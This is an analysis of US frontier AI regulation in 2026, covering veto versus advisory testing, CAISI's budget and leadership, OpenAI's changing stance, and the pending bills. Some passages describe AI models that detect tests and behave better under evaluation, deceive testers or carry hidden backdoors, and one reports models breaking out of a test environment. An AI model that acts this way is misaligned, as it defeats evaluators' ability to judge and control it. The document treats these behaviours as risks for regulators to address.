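The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how accuracy and developers' behaviour interact.

Suppose developers submit 210 models over several years, of which 10 are dangerous and 200 are safe. The government's test flags 8 of the dangerous models (80%) and wrongly flags 20 of the safe ones (10%). Yet fewer than a third of the 28 flagged models are dangerous, because safe models are so much more common.

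With a veto, the government stops all 28 models that fail the test. If it can only advise, and developers follow its advice half the time, they hold back 4 dangerous models and 10 safe ones. The veto stops 4 more dangerous models, but also 10 more safe ones. Two dangerous models pass the test and reach the public either way.

For each additional dangerous model it stops, the veto also stops 2.5 safe ones, so it is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than 2.5 times as bad as stopping a safe one. The veto is clearly worthwhile if safe models are delayed only two months while the company proves that the alarm was false, and dangerous models could help with a biological weapon. It may not be worthwhile if the regulator tends to stop models permanently and the dangers are mostly things like fraud.

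The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Dangerous models stopped (veto / advice) | Safe models stopped (veto / advice) | Extra safe models stopped for each extra dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case: developers follow half of all warnings | 8 / 4 | 20 / 10 | 2.5 |
| Developers follow 90% of warnings | 8 / 7.2 | 20 / 18 | 2.5 |
| Better test: flags 9 dangerous and 4 safe models | 9 / 4.5 | 4 / 2 | 0.4 |
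| Worse test: flags 5 dangerous and 40 safe models | 5 / 2.5 | 40 / 20 | 8 |
| Developers follow ¾ of correct warnings and ¼ of false ones | 8 / 6 | 20 / 5 | 7.5 |
| Developers follow ¼ of correct warnings and ¾ of false ones | 8 / 2 | 20 / 15 | 0.8 |

If developers follow 90% of warnings, the veto stops fewer than one additional dangerous model on average. The ratio of benefit to cost stays the same, but both are much smaller, so the veto may not justify creating a new agency. The veto is far more attractive with a better test, while its costs rise with a worse one.

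In the last two rows, developers no longer treat all warnings alike. Developers know their models well, so they may recognise many false alarms and ignore only those. Advice then stops most of the dangerous models that a veto would stop, while most of the safe models are still released. But developers could instead ignore the correct warnings, because the most capable models are probably both the most dangerous and the most profitable. A company might accept a warning about a minor product and reject one about its flagship. In that case a veto stops four times as many dangerous models as advice does.

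Nobody has measured how often frontier developers would reject a government warning under rules like those OpenAI proposes, because no such rules exist yet. This makes it hard for either side to claim the evidence supports them. Companies may also build safer models if they know a bad one can't be released, which favours the veto, but the example leaves this effect out.

### Can the US government test well enough?

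CAISI, founded in 2023, would need accurate tests under either scheme, and its record so far gives little reason for confidence. MeriTalk reported that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that the centre would still keep AI systems secure, with more emphasis on national security and foreign models.

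The centre is small. According to the think tank IFP, Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brought the total to about $15 million. IFP put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing.

IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigned to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make the centre permanent, thought it needed close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

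The administration also asked for more money, though less than that. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, presented a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. IFP puts the request at $27 million and notes that officials prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington that spring.

| Budget | Yearly amount | Source |
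|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation | $10 million | IFP |
| Cost of a minimal centre | $26 million | IFP |
| CAISI, request for 2027 | $28 million | Gates and Szakal |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Calculated from ABC News |
| Cost of a fully equipped centre | $84 million | IFP |
| Obernolte's estimate of the need | Close to $100 million | FedScoop |

Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill in June. The bill would authorise funding, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The House's spending plan gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, 14% less than the year before, and Gates and Szakal listed no separate House figure for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its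 funding bills on 12 November. The government was running on a temporary funding measure due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

The centre had frequent changes of leadership as well as money problems. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Some people hoped that being closer to the president would bring the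 centre more money, while critics worried that officials might soften its findings to please him or the industry.

Access to models seems to be less of a problem than staffing. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release, and it renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

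CAISI's published evaluations offer little evidence of how well it tests American models before release. Two of the best known, from September 2025 and May 2026, cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 9 June 2026, a week after OpenAI proposed publishing all of the centre's findings, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Senator Ted Budd, citing reports that it had been ordered to stop publishing, asked the White House to let it resume (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). It did not stop completely at first, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, but by November ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

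Secrecy weakens testing without a veto more than it weakens approval before release. OpenAI's plan relies on customers, courts and journalists to pressure a developer that ignores CAISI, and they can't do that if they never see the findings. In the invented example, secrecy would probably lower the share of warnings that developers follow. A secret refusal would still block a model's release, although outsiders couldn't check whether the refusal was fair.

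It is also unclear how much the government listens to its own testers. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw models. CAISI appears to have tested one of them days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Under those conditions, officials might base a veto more on politics than on test results.

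The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is the closest existing example of well-resourced testing without a veto. It examines American models before their release and publishes some of its findings, but it has no power to block a release. Like CAISI, it began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's regular budget, according to ABC News. The gap is even larger relative to the size of the two governments. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of public spending.

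CAISI could not run either scheme properly on $10 million a year. Even IFP's minimal centre, with more than twice that budget, would manage only basic evaluations. For now, published safety claims come from the companies or from assessors they chose, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) complained.

Requiring approval before release gives companies a stronger incentive to pay for testers than testing without a veto does. Under approval, a staff shortage delays products, so the industry has a strong reason to demand more staff. Drug companies agreed to pay fees to the FDA in 1992 for this reason, and reviews became faster. If companies can release their models once a deadline passes, a shortage does them little harm. This counts against the conclusion OpenAI's Lehane reached in June, that the government should build up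 its testing first and discuss a veto later. OpenAI did ask Congress to fund CAISI, but its plan would give other developers no strong reason to join in. Fees also have a disadvantage, because a regulator funded by the industry may become reluctant to offend it.

### When a model suspects that it is being tested

More money would not solve every problem with the tests. IFP explained that results depend on the tools and instructions testers give a model, so finding its highest level of ability takes experimentation. A weak result may only mean that the testers used a poor setup. Staff also have to read long records of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly. Detecting hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave only after a secret signal, is still an open research problem.

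A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Testers sometimes give a model a chance to deceive them, to check whether it behaves as its developers intend. If the model detects the test, it may behave better than it would with real users, and the testers will think it is safer than it is.

If testers can't rule out that a model suspects it is being tested, they can't assume that its good behaviour will continue after release. It still might, because the model might be just as suspicious in ordinary use, or might act the same way whether or not it notices a test. Drug regulation offers no ready-made solution to this problem, since a drug's effects don't change just because it is in a clinical trial.

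In the invented example, suppose suspicion lets half of the dangerous models that the test used to catch pass it. The test now flags 4 dangerous models instead of 8, and still flags 20 safe ones. A veto stops all of the flagged models, while advice that developers follow half the time stops 2 dangerous models and 10 safe ones. The veto therefore stops 2 more dangerous models than advice does, down from 4, but still stops 10 more safe ones. That is 5 extra safe models stopped for each extra dangerous one, twice as many as before.

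The effect would vary with the kind of test. A test that requires good behaviour, such as never trying to deceive the tester, is the easiest to fool, because a model only has to behave well while it suspects it is being watched. Tests of ability are harder to fool because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it could still hide what it can do, and testers would need deeper access to the model to find out.

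A pass mark also turns an uncertain result into a yes or no, and an official pass could reassure customers and judges more than the evidence justifies. Advisers can be more exact. They can report that a model behaved well but suspected it was being tested almost every time, and recommend a limited release with close monitoring. However, the developer can ignore them. An approval agency could instead treat that result as inconclusive and keep the model off the market until it had better evidence, much as the FDA's Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. But if most frontier models came to suspect tests that often, this rule would block nearly all of them, including safe ones.

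## Did the June 2026 position last?

Within a month of Altman's June meetings in Washington, OpenAI was waiting for the government's agreement before releasing a model. The company's stated policy changed less than its practice. In September it pressed Congress for mandatory national rules and backed the independent audits in a pending bill, but it did not ask for a government veto over releases. By December, three bills in Congress would have created such a veto.

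### GPT-5.6 and the "green light"

On 24 June 2026, three weeks after those meetings, Altman discussed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios, reporting on 25 June, described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials would approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

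OpenAI went along with the request. Altman told employees in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 a couple of weeks later.

Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that the model went on general release on 9 July, after OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. Altman told CNBC that day that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he didn't say what the changes were. He said it was good that the government was testing new models for potential problems, "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and he guessed that the next release would go more smoothly.

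OpenAI had just seen how officials could restrict a company that did not satisfy them. The Commerce Department's export controls of 12 June had forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for customers everywhere. Smillie reported that the restrictions ended late that month, after weeks of talks that led Anthropic to add cybersecurity safeguards. Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to Axios' source.

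### Was this approval in all but law?

The process for GPT-5.6 was largely pre-release approval. Officials tested the model and decided which customers could have it, and OpenAI held back the public release until they were satisfied. In the Anthropic case, the government also took a model off the market after its release and let it return once the company had made it safer. In 2023, Altman wanted a licensing agency to have the power to hold a model back and to withdraw permission later, and the administration had now used both powers in about four weeks.

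The main thing missing was a law. The White House had made a request, which OpenAI could in principle have refused, and the executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials had published no standard for GPT-5.6 to meet and faced no binding deadline, and OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge in court.

Axios' source denied that the administration was taking a stricter approach. The source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Claude Mythos, and "this is what's happening with models of that caliber". But a rule for every model above a certain level of ability is a capability threshold, so this explanation makes the arrangement sound more like a licensing system.

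Altman's own three conditions are a reasonable way to judge the process. It was quick, since the public waited only two weeks after the news broke. It is hard to say whether it was understandable or fair, because nobody outside the talks knows what the officials asked OpenAI to change, or whether they held Anthropic to the same standard.

In early August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators complained about this in a letter that cited both the Anthropic order and the limits on GPT-5.6 (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). They asked four questions that a licensing law would normally settle: what standards officials used to judge that a model threatened national security, what legal authority lay behind the export controls, which agencies decided, and what a company could do if it disagreed.

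The senators feared that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino that price was a bigger reason for switching but agreed that the administration's "helter-skelter approach" made things worse.

OpenAI also gained a new reason that summer to want a federal law. Under its June plan, the company would have decided when to release GPT-5.6, but the release was instead subject to something closer to a veto.

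### The August framework and the Astra review

In July OpenAI also disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Congress passed no law in response. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, which would make developers report a loss of control over a model, but they had published an earlier draft in June, before the disclosure.

Altman returned to Capitol Hill on 29 July and told reporters that he was "certainly" supportive of legislation on AI and cybersecurity, though he had not discussed specific proposals, PYMNTS reported. Citing Politico, PYMNTS added that he did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting for frontier models but thought it important that the government be able to test those with new levels of capability. OpenAI's June paper had called for such tests to become mandatory. Altman may have taken "vetting" to mean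 approval, or he may have been less committed to mandatory testing than OpenAI was in its paper.

Another of Altman's answers shows how much had changed since June, when OpenAI proposed that the developer alone should decide when or whether to release a model. Eight weeks after that proposal, reporters asked him when, or if, OpenAI would release its next model. "Not sure," he said. "That's part of what we're here to talk about."

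The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework required by Trump's June order, and met AI companies about it the next day. According to Gioino, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. The administration did not disclose the contents, and in September Axios reported that the White House did not plan to. Smaller developers therefore could not read the rules that the biggest ones had helped to write, and a start-up approaching the frontier would not know when the government expected to hear from it or what the testers would look for.

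Astra, the next model through the process, was the first that OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI says this level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In September, Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed Astra, and he called the review a "productive process". He said it was voluntary but that OpenAI "of course did it".

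Altman's "of course" suggests that he no longer saw refusing as a realistic choice, even though taking part was optional. He said that close work with the safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important as models reached "a quite significant level of capability", which is a reason other than pressure. His comments to Axios don't show whether officials could have delayed Astra if they had disliked the results, so the evidence for informal approval is much stronger for GPT-5.6 than for Astra.

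### What OpenAI asked Congress for in September

On 9 September, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. Lehane, who wrote the text, argued that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He pointed lawmakers to the June paper for details, including common testing, independent assessments, incident reports and stronger cybersecurity.

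Stanciuc reported that the company also wanted Congress to require evaluation "gates" before deployment. A gate is a checkpoint that a model must pass before a project can continue, so legally requiring one could amount to a veto, depending on who decides whether the model has passed.

OpenAI's text does not ask for this. It mentions a gate once, in a list of the company's own safeguards. Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before more people inside OpenAI could use it. The gate applied to this wider internal use, not to public release. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, so the company could hold back its own model, but the gate gave no one outside OpenAI any power to do so.

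The same is true of Lehane's promise that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not make safe enough. The company would make that judgment under its own preparedness framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. OpenAI's position on a veto had not changed, since the federal law Lehane wanted would follow the June paper and let CAISI test models but not block them.

On other points the position had changed. Lehane wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and wrote that meeting them should take priority over making models more capable. A safety bar is a kind of pass mark, and the June paper had none. He also thought the law should make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates what people intended, and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". Somebody would have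 to judge whether a company had demonstrated this, but Lehane didn't say who, or what would happen to a company that failed.

Another proposal covered models that break into someone else's computers during development. If a model got past security controls without permission and saw, changed or destroyed protected information, its developer would have had to promptly notify the victim in writing. Like most of OpenAI's proposals, this would have informed people of a danger without letting them stop the model.

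### The California bills

Lehane also endorsed four bills that had passed California's legislature:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Register AI auditors and hold them to standards of independence |
| SB 1119 | Protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots, with measures such as age checks and audits |
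| AB 1864 | Make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders under federal standards |

He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past, but did not say which. He wrote that the company had changed its mind because of "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". It still preferred that Congress require the technical assessments in SB 813, so that every assessor in the country would meet the same standards, but it was willing to let California go first.

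This is a marked change from August 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that frontier safety was a federal matter. But none of the four bills gives the state a veto over a model, and AB 1864 would restrain DNA suppliers rather than AI companies. It may still be one of the more useful measures against an engineered virus, because it would work whichever AI model the attacker had used.

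According to Stanciuc, Governor Newsom signed two of the four bills on 8 September, but Lehane, in a text dated the following day, described all four as on their way to the governor.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers at a round table in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, CBS News reported. The endorsement covered independent audits of the largest AI companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, contains two such checks, one much stricter than the other.

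The simpler one is a yearly audit for every large developer, meaning one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. An outside auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. OpenAI had proposed almost the same thing in June.

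The stricter check applies only to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. OpenAI, which was earning $2 billion a month by March, would pass the revenue mark in a single quarter. These companies would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safety frameworks are good enough, with a report at least every six months. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

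That definition is less exact than it sounds. Suppose a model would save thousands of lives a year through better medical research, but has a small chance of helping someone cause an epidemic. The assessor would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and two competent assessors could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, which would lead them to opposite conclusions.

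The bill has a good answer to the worry that auditors will compete to be lenient. The department must revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An assessor that wants to stay in business therefore has a reason to report weaknesses, even if its client would rather not hear about them.

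Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He liked that it licenses organisations to assess each company's framework and leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, where they would soon be out of date.

The bill is less flexible about which models it covers. It sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which officials could raise but not lower. Altman had told Senator Ossoff in 2023 that such a threshold would need to come down over time. A dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold could escape every requirement.

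The bill would also take a long time to work. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, the department would have had until the end of June to write the rules for assessors. If the department had then licensed the first assessor that October, OpenAI would have had until October 2028 to hire one.

### Could anyone block a model under the July bill?

In ordinary cases the developer would decide whether to release a model. Its framework must explain how it reviews test results to make that decision, and to decide whether to use the model internally. A court could order the developer to comply with its framework, including any promise not to release a model above a certain level of risk. The department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill does not require it to set a pass mark.

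Large developers would have to register, by filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, in order to develop, release or operate a frontier model. A company that did any of these without registering would face a fine of $10,000 a day. This is the "registration" that Altman offered as an alternative to licensing in his 2023 written testimony. The government would learn who owns the company and whom to contact, but the bill gives it no discretion to refuse registration because a company's models are dangerous.

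The exception is that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation. Unlike an approval rule, this power lets the developer keep a model available while officials are unsure whether a catastrophe is close.

OpenAI had therefore endorsed parts of a bill that contained a kind of veto, but CBS News did not report that it endorsed the veto itself. OpenAI also wanted a uniform national standard, and Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said the bill would create one for transparency, audits and reporting, to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

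The bill began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it had gone no further by September.

### Altman's post on pacing

On 14 September, Altman explained how he thought AI development should slow down. Two days earlier, he had backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "pace the frontier". Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law for this, because competitors might break it by agreeing to slow down together.

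Altman wrote that he would welcome "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI". But Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* that he did not think OpenAI needed to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He also stressed that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it. He had rejected a six-month pause in 2023 for similar reasons, saying he preferred safety standards to a fixed date.

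The post was most concrete about training. Altman wrote that the industry's older safety policies, including OpenAI's, had focused on releasing finished models and left out development. OpenAI has started to prepare "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability".

In its June paper, OpenAI had proposed only to monitor the risks that arise before a release. The safety cases also resemble the standards Altman described to Senator Hawley in 2023, which a model must pass "before training". But a safety case's value depends on who judges it. Gary Marcus, who proposed safety cases at the same Senate hearing, wanted independent scientists to review them. In Constantin's account of the post, OpenAI writes them, and no regulator has to accept them before training starts.

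Altman did support outside checks more generally, including safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, as Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also warned against both losing control of powerful systems and letting a few organisations control them. These two concerns can conflict, as critics of his 2023 licensing proposal had pointed out.

### Was the jump in capabilities the real reason?

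OpenAI said it wanted stronger rules because the models had improved faster than expected, and there is evidence for this. Astra had reached a level of cyber capability that none of the company's earlier models had. Lehane cited research showing that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He also cited an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution".

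The explanation accounts for the urgency better than the details. If models had become so dangerous that voluntary commitments were no longer enough, it isn't obvious why advice from CAISI would be. Altman had argued in 2023 that more capable models would need a licence, and these models were more capable. Lehane did not discuss why the jump justified mandatory tests and audits but not a veto.

Several critics doubted the company's motives. Stanciuc observed that a company asking for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind. Constantin mentioned sceptics who thought the industry's interest in slowing down was not purely altruistic. Axios noted the complaint that rules supported by OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. Lehane tried to pre-empt this complaint by proposing, as Altman had in 2023, to exempt start-ups and anyone else far from the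 frontier.

According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks might end with the industry policing itself. If they were right, OpenAI was publicly asking for mandatory rules while backing the weakest version on offer. Lehane argued in OpenAI's defence that waiting too long was the greater risk, and that the company would support serious proposals even if it would have designed them differently.

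### The White House accord and its deadlines

Congress had not acted by 29 September, when Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* noted that Washington was also considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

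Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In June, OpenAI had wanted civilian scientists at the Commerce Department to take the lead and objected to giving an intelligence agency that role.

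The task force began work in mid-October by telling AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehaved. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The tone is odd for a voluntary scheme, but it fits how the administration had handled releases over the summer.

The accord at first set no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies would face no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Further deadlines in January cover control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to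 ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI will probably have an outside auditor long before any federal law requires one. Four weeks is very little time to find a qualified auditor when the profession barely exists and five other companies are also looking. The accord also seems to lack the most useful part of the FRONTIER Act's design, which is that auditors need a government licence that can be revoked.

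### Three bills with the power to block a model

By early December, bills in Congress went well beyond what OpenAI had proposed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests or verifies | How the government could stop a model |
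|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent organisations | Withhold the approval that each release needs |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, though there are no binding federal safety standards |

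The MONITOR Act, which would require a licence for advanced models and have outside experts check them, is the closest to what Altman described to Senator Kennedy in 2023. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. They evidently thought the summer's informal approval had become normal practice, regardless of what the June order said about licences.

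The SAFE AI Act is stricter in other ways. Government staff would test models before a company could use them, even internally, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Altman and his co-founders had suggested such a limit in May 2023. Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

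None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. This is awkward for OpenAI, which offered in its June paper to accept federal duties in return for preemption and ruled out a veto. Lehane wrote in September that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". All three bills would raise it, but on terms nearly the reverse of those OpenAI proposed.

The bills had little chance of passing in 2026. A Congress ends in early January after an election, and unfinished bills lapse with it. Hashim and colleagues say Democrats will control the next one, which should help the sponsors, nearly all of whom are Democrats. But Trump would still have to sign a bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Only the SAFE AI Act had formal support from both parties, and its one Republican supporter was Celeste Maloy. Obernolte, who introduced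 the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

### Limits on superintelligence

Altman's most recent major statement is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he and Greg Brockman published on 30 November. It addresses how capable AI should become, a broader question than who approves a release. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that keeping people in control was also a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

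According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each further step in capability. This goes further than the 2023 licensing proposal in one respect, because a limit could rule out some models for everyone, whereas a licensing agency would have let a company build a more capable model once it had passed the tests.

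A company would also have to meet a condition before moving on, as it would under an approval system. But in Altman and Brockman's proposal, as Constantin describes it, the developers would set that condition by agreement, so a company that refused to join could carry on. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could impose a limit on a company that had never agreed to one.
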